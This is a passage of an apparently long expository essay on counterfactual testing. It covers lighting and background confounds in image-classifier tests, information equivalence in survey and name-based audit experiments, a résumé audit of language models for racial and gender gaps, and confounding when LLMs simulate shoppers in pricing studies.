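The bottom right cell is the usual cut-and-paste swap, with a new background and the old light. Accuracy there is 30 points lower than on the original, and the table splits this drop into three parts:

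- Background: 90 − 75 = 15 points. This is the cost of a new background when the light on the cow is right for it.
- Lighting: 90 − 80 = 10 points. This is the cost of the wrong light on the old background.
- Interaction: 30 − 15 − 10 = 5 points. Wrong light costs 10 points on the old background but 15 on the new one.

A tester who reports the effect of the background as 30 points reports twice the true effect of 15. The other 15 points are the average gap between the pasted picture (60%) and the counterfactual one (75%). With other figures, the swap could understate the effect.

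The interaction depends on both causes together, so the drop attributed to each depends on which changes first. If the tester changes the background and then spoils the light, each step lowers the score by 15 points. In the other order, the light lowers it by 10 and the background by 20. Averaging over both orders, as Shapley values do, gives 17.5 for the background and 12.5 for the light. The answer to the question about place is still 90 − 75, or 15 points.

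The size and even the direction of the interaction depend on the scale. Expressed as odds, the four accuracies are 9 to 1, 4 to 1, 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. Wrong light alone multiplies the odds by 4/9, and a new background alone multiplies them by 1/3. Without an interaction, both together would give odds of 1.33 to 1, or an accuracy of 57%. The actual accuracy of 60% is slightly higher, so on this scale the two changes together do a little less harm than expected.

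Xiao and colleagues had no correctly lit swaps, and Leclerc and colleagues changed the backdrop and the light together, so neither study covered all four combinations of original or new background with right or wrong lighting. The hardest combination to make is the original background with the wrong lighting. Violante, Kopanas and colleagues (2026) made such pictures to train an image editor in *Lighting-Consistent Object Transfer Across Radiance Fields*. They rendered a room with an object, the same room without it, and the object alone under different lighting. Then they pasted the wrongly lit object into the empty room. From 30 rooms they got about 1,900 correct images and more than 51,000 wrongly lit ones. The pasted objects also cast no shadows, so the wrongly lit images combine wrong shading with a missing shadow.

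### Physical errors or traces of editing

Cutting out an object and pasting it into a picture leaves a seam around it, so a classifier that does worse on the picture may be responding to the seam. One check is to cut out the correctly lit object and paste it back into its own scene. Any loss of accuracy must then come from the cutting and pasting.

In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in models trained to detect physical errors. They rendered 500 families of scenes, each with one correct image and ten images that break a physical rule. The errors include shadows that are missing or point the wrong way, objects that float, and mirrors that show the wrong object.

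They made some of these violations by changing the scene's parameters, for example by lifting an object off the floor. They made others by compositing, which means combining parts of separately rendered images, such as adding a shadow rendered with the light in another position. Some violations can be made either way. For example, a tester can make a shadow point in the wrong direction by altering the lighting geometry or by transferring a shadow from another image.

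This allowed a test with a held-out construction method, where the model learns from violations made one way and is tested on the same kinds of violations made the other way. It should do about as well as before if it has learned the physical rule, and worse if it has learned to spot halos and colour shifts left by one method.

The table gives macro-F1 scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that takes images and text, after training on 300 of the families. F1 combines the share of a category's images that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that category. Macro-F1 averages these scores, giving each category equal weight.

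| Test images | Is there a violation? | Which one? |
|---|---|---|
| New scenes, familiar construction | 94.8 | 64.0 |
| New shapes, materials and lighting | 86.7 | 52.4 |
| New construction method | 77.9 | 40.8 |

The model's score for identifying which rule was broken fell 23.2 points when the images were constructed by a new method, twice as much as when they had a new appearance. The margin of error was at most 2.6 points, so chance doesn't explain the fall. The model had relied heavily on signs of how the images were made. It had also learned something that carried over to the new method, since always giving the same answer would score only 1.5.

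Esfahani and colleagues matched the two methods for the size of the affected area and the strength of the change. The images in the new test may still have been inherently harder. People scored 82.0 on the familiar kind of image, but the researchers give no human score for images made with the new method.

Some of the high scores are doubtful too. In an earlier pilot, the model scored 99.0 on missing contact shadows, the dark lines where objects touch the floor. Removing these lines can leave a bright rim, which may be what the model detected. The model mislabeled every image in which an object's shading and shadow came from different lights as having the wrong shadow direction, a closely related category.

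Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B reported a violation in nearly every image, including 98% of the correct ones, so its answers don't show that it could tell correct scenes from faulty ones. The model dates from 2023, and the two newer models in the study have only 7 and 8 billion parameters. Today's largest models may do much better.

The same precaution is useful when testing an ordinary classifier. Many renderers allow a light to affect only selected objects, so a tester can give a cow lighting that doesn't match the scene without cutting and pasting it. If the classifier loses as much accuracy on these images as on pasted ones, the seam is probably not the cause. If it loses accuracy only on the pasted ones, the tester has measured the effect of pasting, not lighting.

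### Image generators as test-makers

An image generator can change the background and the light on the object in one step. Wu, Rubanova and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Assets*, trained one on pairs of frames from the same video, which show the same objects in different positions. The generator stores the appearance of each object and of the background separately, so a user can place an object against the background from another picture. It then redraws the object with light and shadows adapted to the new scene. The object's pixels therefore change, which loses the main advantage of pasting.

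In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) tested whether 16 generators and editors released over four years get the light right. They used photographs of about 1,000 indoor scenes, taken with a flash pointing in various directions. Each scene contained a real grey ball, whose shading shows where the light came from. In each photograph, they covered the ball with a flat grey disc, asked each model to draw a matt grey ball there, and compared its shading with that of the real one.

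The median error in the direction of the light ranged from 11.38° for the best model, FLUX.1 Fill, to 34.84° for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The measuring method may be off by up to about 9°, so the best result is close to the smallest error the method can detect. Lighting had not improved over time, and no later model beat FLUX.1 Fill, which came out in November 2024. Larger models were not consistently more accurate, and the best closed models were slightly worse than the best open ones.

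The errors were systematic. With the three worst models excluded, the typical error was about 12° for light from the front, 20° to 23° from the side, and 42° from above and behind. The models tended to draw light as coming from nearer the camera than it should. A set of generated test images would therefore have too much frontal light, and a classifier that has trouble with side light would look better than it is. Colour was less of a problem, since every model's median colour error was below the level at which people see two clearly different colours.

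A tester can't rely on spotting these errors by eye. Earlier studies suggest that people begin to notice inconsistent light in real scenes when its direction is off by about 30° to 40°, and the errors in most of the generated balls were smaller than that. A classifier might still respond to them. The benchmark covers only indoor scenes with one main light and none from behind, so it gives no direct evidence about cows on beaches.

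Repairing a pasted object is harder than drawing a new ball, because the editor has to remove the old light before it can add the new. Violante and colleagues asked Google's image editor Nano Banana to match the light on several pasted objects to their scenes, add realistic shadows, and change nothing else. It made a truck's shadow too strong for the scene, spread green onto the base of a plant pot, and left a locomotive with light that didn't suit its new surroundings.

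Their own editor, though trained for this task, also sometimes changed more than the light. It turned a metal kettle into what looked like glass in an otherwise realistic-looking picture. If a classifier then failed to recognise the kettle, a tester might blame the new background when the cause was the new material. Removing objects carries a similar risk. Violante and colleagues trained their own removal program because general-purpose editors occasionally altered other parts of the background.

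Xiao and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2020. They filled the holes in their backgrounds with strips of scenery instead of using a neural network, because a network might have learned that flowers often have insects on them. It could then fill a gap in a picture of a flower with an insect, which is what the tester was trying to remove.

Rendered scenes let researchers measure how far a repair falls short. Violante and colleagues tested their method, which repairs a whole three-dimensional scene, on nine computer-made scenes for which they could also render the correctly lit result. Their method came closer to the correct pictures than three older methods did. Its typical pixel error was roughly 7% of the full brightness range, against 10% for the best of the older methods. Part of that error comes from reconstructing the scene in three dimensions, not from the lighting.

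A small pixel error can still change a classifier's answer, so a tester should compare the answers as well as the pixels. She can paste an object into a rendered scene, let the editor repair the result, and run the classifier on both the repaired picture and the correct rendering. The gap between the two outputs is specific to that editor and classifier. A photograph has no correct version to compare with, and it doesn't contain enough information to determine one. The gap measured on renderings is therefore a guide to photographs only if the editor makes similar errors on both.

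## Word swaps and what readers infer from them

Changing a word doesn't leave the visible traces that editing an image can, and a résumé looks equally natural with either name at the top. But readers infer details that a text leaves out. When Americans read that an unnamed country is a democracy, they also tend to imagine it as richer and more closely allied with the United States, and those beliefs may affect their answers to later questions.

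Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, identified the conditions under which a researcher can attribute the effect of a changed word to the belief it was meant to change. They studied surveys in which people respond to short invented scenarios, where changing a word can also change other beliefs. In their review of political science, researchers showed any awareness of this problem in only 14% of scenario-based experiments.

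### Information equivalence

Their analysis uses four main variables:

- Z is the wording that the researcher changes, here "a democracy" (1) or "not a democracy" (0).
- D is the intended belief, here whether the reader thinks the country is a democracy.
- B stands for background beliefs about things that the form of government doesn't affect, such as which continent the country is on.
- Y is the response, here whether the reader supports a military strike against the country.

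The researcher wants to know how a reader's belief about the intended attribute (D) affects the reader's response (Y) when the reader's other beliefs (B) are held fixed, but the experiment measures the effect of the text version (Z) on Y. Two versions of a text are information equivalent if they differ only in what they make the reader believe about the intended attribute, so that B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every reader.

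Randomly assigning people to read one version or the other makes the two groups alike, on average, in their politics, temperament and other traits, but the versions can still lead them to infer different things. As an invented example, suppose that believing a country is a democracy lowers support for a strike by 10 points, and believing it is an ally lowers support by another 20. Everyone accepts the label, but 50% of those who read "a democracy" also assume the country is an ally, compared with 20% of the others. That 30-point difference lowers average support by another 6 points, so the estimated effect is 16 points instead of 10. Surveying a million people would not remove the extra 6 points. Even if the belief about democracy had no effect, the estimate would still be 6 points.

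Readers treat the word the researcher chose as evidence about other things. Those who know that many democracies are in Europe will think a country more likely to be European if they hear that it is a democracy, just as age was evidence about gender in the face collection. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "realistic Bayesian" model of the reader. It predicts shifts in background beliefs about whatever goes together with democracy in the real world. The same factors would confound a study of real countries. Readers who rely on stereotypes would also make unwanted inferences, though different ones.

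Under information equivalence, researchers can also correct for readers who ignore the label. If the label changes what 80% of readers believe about the government and lowers average support by 8 points, the effect among that 80% is 8/0.8, or a drop of 10 points. The calculation assumes that nobody takes the label to mean its opposite and that the label affects the response only through D. If the label also shifts background beliefs, the second assumption usually fails, and the result may be far from the effect of D or even have the opposite sign.

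### The democracy experiment

In July 2015, Dafoe and colleagues surveyed 3,080 Americans online, using a scenario adapted from Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks's study of why democracies seldom fight one another. In the scenario, a country will have its first nuclear bomb within six months and has refused all requests to stop. Some respondents read that the country is a democracy and others that it is not. All reported whether they would support using force against it.

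Respondents also answered questions about ten background attributes of the country: its region, income per head, religion, race, oil reserves, military spending, alliance with the United States, trade and joint military exercises with the United States, and investment in the United States. Dafoe and colleagues asked about conditions ten years earlier so that respondents would be less likely to treat the answers as consequences of the present government. They call such questions placebo tests. Each answer is a negative control outcome, something the treatment cannot affect, measured to check whether the comparison has changed more than intended.

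In the basic version, all ten beliefs shifted. Respondents who read "a democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and mostly Christian country that traded with the United States and was allied with it. Beliefs about military spending shifted least, as the researchers had expected, because military spending has no clear relationship with democracy in the real world.

They tried three remedies. The simplest was to ask respondents to think abstractly, by telling them that the situation was general and not about a particular country in the news. This made little difference. A respondent who isn't thinking of any particular country can still draw on what democracies are usually like.

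Another remedy was to specify the country's military strength, trade and alliances. This reduced the differences in beliefs about alliance and trade, and about the closely related topics of joint exercises and investment, but most of those differences did not disappear. Beliefs about region, income, religion, race and oil, which the added sentences didn't mention, still differed widely.

The most effective remedy was to describe a chance event that determined the attribute. Every respondent read that Country A had been a fragile democracy five years ago, with a popular president whose loss would probably lead to a military coup. Then an officer shot at the president. In one version the bullet hit the president's head and the army took over, while in the other it hit the shoulder and the country remained a democracy. Most of the differences in respondents' beliefs became much smaller, and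 even beliefs about alliance and trade were more alike than when the description had specified them. Where a bullet lands reveals nothing about a country's religion or oil, so readers have a reason to treat the form of government as the result of an intervention and less reason to infer the country's other traits from it.

In every version, respondents were less willing to attack a democracy, and the estimated effect was slightly larger with the assassination story than without it. The shifts in background beliefs had therefore not created the effect, although the basic version alone could not have shown this. The lack of a decrease is a little surprising, because people are presumably less willing to attack a rich ally. But the assassination story concerns a particular kind of country, and Americans may care especially about fragile democracies. They may also sympathise with a president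 who survives a shooting. To check these explanations, the researchers wrote another version in which the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy. The estimated effect of believing the country to be a democracy was similar, and again slightly larger.

Adding details can make matters worse. If the text places the country in the Middle East, beliefs about religion may differ more between the two versions, because the negative correlation between democracy and having a Muslim majority is stronger there than in the world as a whole. Specifying a consequence of democracy holds part of democracy's effect fixed. With enough details, the text may describe a country that nobody can believe exists, such as a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal trials. Naming a real country supplies many details at once, but when another survey named Iran, some differences in background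 beliefs remained.

Readers can still draw different inferences when a scenario attributes an outcome to chance. In a scenario about subsidised childcare, a firm allotted places by lottery, and respondents read that they had won or lost. Winners and losers still formed somewhat different beliefs about the firm. The text did not give the odds, so losers could suspect that the firm offered only a few places for show, while winners could assume that it offered many. For other attributes, such as a person's race or whether a country is Belgium or Egypt, it is hard to think of a suitable chance event.

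### What names signal

Dafoe and colleagues also tested a scenario about a welfare applicant with a name such as Emily or Latoya. Respondents inferred different things about her life depending on her name. When the scenario included an assessment of her quality as a worker, the name had less effect on their beliefs about her work history and criminal convictions, but it still affected their beliefs about whether she grew up poor and whether she would soon have another child.

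In *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, Landgrave and Weller (2021) asked American online workers what they inferred from twelve men's names. About 65 people rated each name. The table gives the results for six of the names.

| Name | Most common answer for race or ethnicity | Working or lower-middle class | Not a citizen by birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Miller | White (91%) | 17% | 16% |
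| Nicholas Smith | White (86%) | 22% | 22% |
| Kobe Jefferson | Black (82%) | 40% | 9% |
| Jamal Gaines | Black (85%) | 58% | 20% |
| Joe Martinez | Hispanic (81%) | 34% | 35% |
| Michael Gonzalez | Hispanic (82%) | 60% | 48% |

Replacing Ethan Miller with Jamal Gaines changes readers' beliefs about class as well as race. Kobe Jefferson and Jamal Gaines signal race about equally strongly but differ in class. The researchers had paired Hispanic surnames with English first names because Spanish first names would suggest immigration even more strongly. In a separate comparison, raters were about 19 points more likely to think a "Jose" was a non-citizen than a "Joe" with the same surname.

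In October 2018, Landgrave and Weller emailed 4,460 state legislators under the twelve names, posing as a student who wanted help registering to vote. The reply rate fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of raters who saw a name as low-status. This relationship was about as strong after controlling for how Black, Hispanic, female or foreign each name seemed. In that analysis, seeming Black had no detectable effect of its own, while seeming Hispanic still lowered the reply rate. But twelve names are too few to separate five overlapping impressions reliably. The raters were also much younger than the typical legislator and less often Republican. The researchers tried to get ratings from legislators, but the legislators would not answer questions about race.

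An earlier study of legislators, Butler and Homola's *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (2017), reached a different conclusion. It reanalysed 6,951 emails sent under 123 names: 46 white, 35 Black and 42 Latino. White legislators had replied more often to white names. If these legislators were responding to signs of wealth or party, a Black name common among richer people should have got more replies than one common among poorer people. Butler and Homola looked up nearly 9.3 million voters with the same first names and recorded their income, education, housing, turnout and party. Within the racial groups, none of the 15 correlations between these facts and the reply rates was statistically significant, and the two that came closest ran opposite to the predicted direction. The gap between white and nonwhite names also remained when they controlled for the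 other signals.

This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, and it uses ten times as many names as the later study. Names may signal class without harming the experiment, as long as readers don't respond to that signal. However, with roughly 40 names in a group, a correlation must reach about 0.3 to be significant, so the test could have missed a modest effect. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in absolute value.

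The two studies also differ in that Butler and Homola used the actual circumstances of people with each name, whereas Landgrave and Weller used what readers believe about those people. Legislators can respond only to their own beliefs. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, argue that Americans know too little about economic conditions for census-style data to stand in for their impressions. Age presents the same difficulty. Johfre tested 228 names and found that most of them strongly signal age, but that people's guesses match the true average birth year poorly. Older-sounding names were also much more likely to seem white than Black.

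Crabtree and colleagues collected 151,899 judgements from 11,530 people about 1,000 full names. On average, respondents assumed that people with Black names had less education and income than people with white or Asian names, and that people with Hispanic names had less still. When the researchers stated the person's education in one survey, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names and the same degree, though the difference was much smaller for Ivy League degrees.

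In an email experiment, even good details in the message may come too late to affect the recipient's response. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* points out that the recipient sees the sender's name before deciding whether to open the email. Anyone who deletes it unread has responded to the name alone.

### Can race change on its own?

Landgrave and Weller treat class as a second signal that contaminates the signal of race. This assumes a boundary between race and class, but philosophers, lawyers and social scientists disagree about whether one exists. The disagreement also matters in court. In a 2020 sex discrimination decision, the US Supreme Court described a test that changes one thing at a time and checks whether the outcome changes.

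One tradition in statistics holds that something can be a cause only if someone could in principle manipulate it, and nobody can randomly assign a person's race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, therefore suggested studying perceptions of race, which an experimenter can change. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, proposed dividing race into elements such as skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status. A researcher can then expose people to a racial cue, such as a name, or study members of the same group who differ in one element. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won’t Cooperate with Reality*, suspected that these experiments change only the conditions in which people encounter race, not race itself or its elements.

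In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that audits don't measure the effect of race alone "because there is no such thing to measure". On her view, race is a system of social meanings that grew out of slavery, segregation and other practices, so it changes what everything else on a résumé means. If a Black and a white applicant both list a high school diploma, an employer who knows that the city neglected its Black schools may value the two diplomas differently. A researcher could add a test score or a famous school, but each addition brings further assumptions. If the researcher somehow cancelled all these assumptions, only skin colour or the sound of a name would be left, and disliking those would be no different from disliking freckles. Kohler-Hausmann still accepts audits as evidence of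 discrimination. She argues that they persuade us because most people already agree that applicants with these credentials should be treated the same.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that an audit doesn't have to manipulate race. It changes a signal of race to what it would have been if the applicant had been of another race. Art dealers could do something similar to learn whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. They can't turn a forgery into an original, but they can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Authenticity matters only because people value it, yet it is distinct from the label. For Weinberger, race can likewise be a social construct without being identical to its signals.

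This answers the worry about manipulation, but Weinberger also requires that the names differ only in what they reveal about race. This condition is information equivalence, and Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies here too, because someone has to decide what counts as a feature other than race. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that if seeing someone as Black partly consists in making assumptions about class, a researcher who holds class fixed has removed part of what she set out to measure, whereas if class is separate, she has removed a confounder. They think researchers often choose between these views according to their own idea of fairness, without admitting it. They conclude that each test needs an explicit account of what race is and of what fair treatment would be, not that tests are impossible.

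Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, try to keep causal models while granting that race is a social construct. When a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object, "red" and "crimson" describe the same cause at two levels of detail. They propose that race is related to its social and physical constituents in the same way. Changing race therefore requires changing some of those constituents, just as turning a red object blue requires changing its exact shade. As with total cholesterol, an instruction to change race is ambiguous until the modeler specifies which lower-level changes count, and different choices can lead to different verdicts about discrimination.

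Much of this dispute is about how to describe the effect, because Weinberger and Kohler-Hausmann both accept audits as evidence of discrimination. The practical choice resembles the one between direct and total effects in the picture of the rainy garden. Suppose a reader infers from a name that an applicant is Black, and from this that he grew up poor. The belief about race then causes the belief about class, so the total effect of the racial belief includes the route through class, but the direct effect doesn't. Most people would say that an employer who rejects Black applicants because he assumes they are badly educated is discriminating, so there is a good case for including such routes.

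Including what readers infer from the name itself is harder to defend. Raters thought Jamal Gaines was more likely to be poor than Kobe Jefferson, although they identified both as Black about equally often. An audit that uses only Jamal Gaines as its Black name will attribute this extra difference to race. Using many names for each group makes the result depend less on any one name, but if distinctively Black names in general suggest poverty for reasons other than race, the average will still be biased.

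### Résumé audits of language models

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known audit of human employers in 2004. Applicants with white-sounding names were about 50% more likely to get a call-back, but the difference was only 3.2 percentage points because call-backs were rare. Gao and colleagues set much the same task in their 2026 audit of fourteen language models, mentioned at the start.

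The researchers combined about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs with invented candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in first and last name. The researchers prompted the models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for one candidate at a time. They set the models to give their most likely answer instead of sampling, and switched off hidden reasoning in the models that had it.

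The table gives the results for five models, each of which judged 24,024 pairs. The gap is the rate of "yes" for white-coded names minus the rate for Black-coded ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Only the white-coded name got "yes" | Only the Black-coded name got "yes" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |
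| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured white-coded names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black-coded names and four had no clear gap. The nine fell to seven after a correction for testing so many models. Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models in that test favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

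Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in the training after a model's initial learning from text reversed the gap. That is plausible, but they compared finished models, which differ in many other ways. Even models from the same company differed. The larger Llama-3.3-70B had no clear racial gap, unlike the 8B model in the table.

Names can influence a model's answers even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two candidates in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4% of them, but the differences went in opposite directions and nearly canceled. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a larger average gap but gave different answers in only 975 pairs. Some of these differences may be noise, since a model's service can return different answers to the same prompt even at these settings. Running each résumé twice with the same name would show how many.

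Other audits changed different details or gave models different tasks. *FAIRE* (2025) asked models both to score and to rank résumés with different racial and gender cues, and found noticeable differences in the scores. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) tested twelve models on 40 job descriptions and varied education as well as gender and race. Comparing the effect of a name with that of an openly stated difference in education helps show how large the name effect is. An early audit by Akshaj Veldanda and colleagues in 2023 found no detectable bias, but Gao and colleagues object that its résumés also differed in education and experience. Small samples could also explain null results. Twelve of the fourteen racial gaps in the 2026 audit were smaller than 2 points, and a test with a few hundred pairs could easily miss them.

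The 2026 results come from a single prompt and entry-level jobs in the United States. Many of the models tested were their developers' smaller ones, and the newest dated from April 2026. The audit therefore doesn't show how the strongest current models would respond, especially when they reason before answering.

Gao and colleagues also used the second of the three remedies, specifying many details. In the human studies, that remedy did not remove all the differences in background beliefs, and the audit reports no placebo tests of what the models inferred from the names. Without such tests, we can't tell whether the 3.01-point gap for Llama-3.1-8B overstates or understates how much it favours applicants for being Black. The model may associate the Black-coded names with poverty. If it also marks poor applicants down, the gap understates that preference. If it instead makes allowance for hardship,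 some of the gap is a preference for people who have overcome poverty.

### Which conclusions need a name that signals only race

An auditor who wants to show that names affect a screener's decisions needs only a fair comparison between names. If Jamal Gaines is turned down where Ethan Miller would have got an interview, he has lost the interview whether the screener responded to his race, his supposed class or his supposed age. An employer who finds such a gap can hide the names and test again without knowing the reason for it. Whatever the names signal, the reversal between GPT-3.5-turbo and the later models shows that the models respond differently to the same lists of names, though not necessarily to race.

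An estimate of how a screener treats Black applicants in general needs representative names, though the names don't have to signal race alone. Audits use distinctive names because readers have to notice the difference. Butler and Homola mention, in reviewing earlier research, that people with distinctively Black names tend to differ in their circumstances from other Black people. Many Black applicants also have names that no reader would identify as Black. For them the gap in treatment could be smaller, or could appear only at the interview.

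The requirement becomes strict when the conclusion gives race as the reason. The claim "The model prefers Black applicants to equally qualified white ones from the same background" requires names that don't also change the apparent background. The same names are needed to claim that a gap reflects racial hostility instead of assumptions about class, or to compare the size of racial and class bias. The claim that a screener discriminates by race requires less if discrimination includes assumptions about class that follow from the perceived race, but the auditor still has to rule out the effects of anything the name suggests independently of race.

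Choosing names with similar class ratings helps with those other routes. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, provide ratings of 336 first names on 26 characteristics for this purpose. But if readers usually associate Black names with a lower class, the matched Black names will be unusual, and the test will leave out the assumptions that many Black applicants face. An auditor can run the comparison with matched names and again with typical ones. The matched names give a better estimate of the effect of race with apparent class held fixed, while the typical ones come closer to what applicants with distinctively Black names experience.

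## Changed prompts as evidence rather than intervention

Researchers and market research firms use language models to simulate people by describing a shopper or a voter in a prompt and asking a question. They then change one detail and ask again, hoping the difference between the answers shows how real people would respond to the change. But a language model learns from text in which details go together for reasons, so changing one detail can also change what the model fills in about whatever the prompt leaves out, including what sort of person is answering.

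### Setting a detail and learning a detail

In its basic training, a language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it, which is a form of conditioning. The prices, ages and illnesses in the training text had causes that also affected the rest of the text, rather than being assigned at random. A $15 bottle of detergent tends to appear in descriptions of expensive shops, so a stated price of $15 is evidence of an expensive shop.

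Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns that whichever box someone opens contains the prize, which is true of the expert. Suppose the model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and picks box 1 at random (A = 1). Conditioning on that choice, it predicts a prize with certainty, so P(prize | A = 1) is 1. But a choice made without knowing where the prize is gives no evidence of its location, so the true chance, P(prize | do(A = 1)), is 1/2.

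Ortega and colleagues wrote about models that treat their own actions as evidence. A price that a tester picks at random is like the random choice of box, since nothing about the shop or the shopper determined it.

If the model can see where the prize is before choosing, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction, which is why extra details in a prompt might help. The paper also shows that suitable training can teach a system to treat some data as interventions, so the problem comes from how people usually train these models and isn't a fixed limit.

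### A fixed population and a shifting one

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, write the problem as two averages. L is what the prompt says about the simulated person, such as age and sex. X is the person's full set of attributes, most of them unstated. A is the treatment and Y the response. An experiment needs the average over a fixed population (with sums here in place of their integrals):

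E[Y(a) | L] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] × P(X = x | L)

The model supplies the average over a population that shifts with the treatment:

E[Y | A = a, L] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] × P(X = x | A = a, L)

The formulas differ only in the last factor, which gives the frequency of each kind of person. This factor is the same for every treatment in the first formula but depends on the treatment a in the second. Lin and colleagues call the resulting change in the simulated population "user drift."

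The same formulas work if X includes the person's surroundings. Suppose half of all shops have cheap rival products and half have expensive ones, and a shopper buys a detergent with these invented probabilities:

| Price of the detergent | Rivals are cheap | Rivals are expensive |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| $10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With the mix of shops fixed, raising the price from $5 to $10 lowers the chance of a purchase from 0.75 to 0.30, a drop of 0.45. If the model instead fills in cheap rivals 90% of the time for a $5 detergent and only 10% of the time for a $10 detergent, its answers average 0.63 and 0.46, a drop of just 0.17. The other 0.28 disappears because raising the price also moved the simulated shoppers to more expensive shops. Drift can also exaggerate an effect, if the people it brings in respond more strongly in the same direction.

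Human readers also draw unintended conclusions when two versions of a text lack information equivalence, but they remain the same people, while a model simulates whoever the prompt suggests. Lin and colleagues give the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may respond as a serious athlete would if the coach discusses the man's exercise in technical terms, and as someone less active if the coach speaks more generally. A difference in satisfaction could then come from the difference between the coaches or between the simulated men.

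Changing the description of the person has similar side effects. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, point out that "65 years old" may also imply retirement, poorer health or a different income. They call this a "composite intervention".

### The pricing study

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2025, first circulated in 2023), Gui and Toubia tested the problem on a classic marketing question, how demand depends on price. They chose 40 grocery and household products and gave each 11 prices, from zero to twice its regular price at Walmart. The prompt placed a customer in a grocery store, named the product and its price, and asked for "purchase" or "not purchase". They collected 50 answers per prompt from GPT-4o-mini, or 22,000 in all. They also surveyed 1,000 Americans, asking each about all 40 products at random prices,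 and excluded nine respondents.

People bought less as the price rose, but the model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell. This pattern held when the researchers left out the price of zero.

In separate prompts, the model had to fill in facts that the current price could not have changed or that an experiment would hold constant. As the stated price rose, so did the model's guesses for what the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing product, and the number of days until the product expired. These correlations are plausible in real shops, but raising one price in an experiment doesn't change what a customer paid last time.

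These guesses could explain the odd demand curve. If the rival's price rises too, the product never looks expensive, which flattens the curve. If a low price comes with a close expiry date, the low price is a reason not to buy, which could make demand rise at first. But the study measured the guesses and the purchases separately, so it doesn't show that the guesses produced the purchases. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) reports another cause, found by rerunning the study with GPT-4o and reading the model's written reasoning. GPT-4o often took a price of zero for a mistake and declined to buy.

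The comparison with people is also flawed. Each person saw 40 products, some free and some at double the usual price, and could easily have noticed that the prices were arbitrary, whereas the model saw one price at a time. Gui and Toubia acknowledge this difference, and it may account for part of the gap.

### Adding details to the prompt

With ordinary data, researchers deal with confounding by controlling for the other variables. In a simulation, they can do the equivalent by stating those variables in the prompt. For each product, Gui and Toubia generated 500 customers, specifying their age, income, occupation and other traits, and asked the same customers about every price. The demand curve improved but still didn't match the human one.

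For Coca-Cola, they also fixed the price of a competing product at $8.26, the regular price of the Coca-Cola itself. The model could no longer infer the competitor's price from the treatment, but now it gave that price too much weight. The simulated customers bought the Coca-Cola if it cost no more than its rival and otherwise didn't, so demand fell in a single step. Real shoppers often don't know what the rival costs, or don't care. The researchers compare this to focalism, people's tendency to give extra weight to whatever a question mentions. Controlling for a variable in existing data can't cause this problem, because the customers have already decided.

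They then tried adding details about real people who had answered the same pricing questions in another survey. The error is the average distance between the model's purchase probability and the human one:

| Details in the prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic details | 0.225 |
| The same, plus how easily the person spends money | 0.097 |
| Plus two measures of impatience | 0.099 |
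| Plus risk aversion | 0.141 |
| 25 details | 0.203 |
| 30 details | 0.193 |

Adding one relevant detail more than halved the error, but most of that gain was gone once all the details had been added. Gui and Toubia suggest focalism as the reason. But they added the details in only one order, so we can't tell from the table whether the error rose because of the number of details or their kind. Adding risk aversion accounts for about 40% of the rise from the lowest error to the highest, and it might have raised the error as much if it had been added second.

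In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Zhicheng Lin (2027) treats two problems as one threat to validity, "background-reconstruction confounding". The model fills in whatever the prompt omits, and it may overuse whatever the prompt includes.

### Telling the model that the price is random

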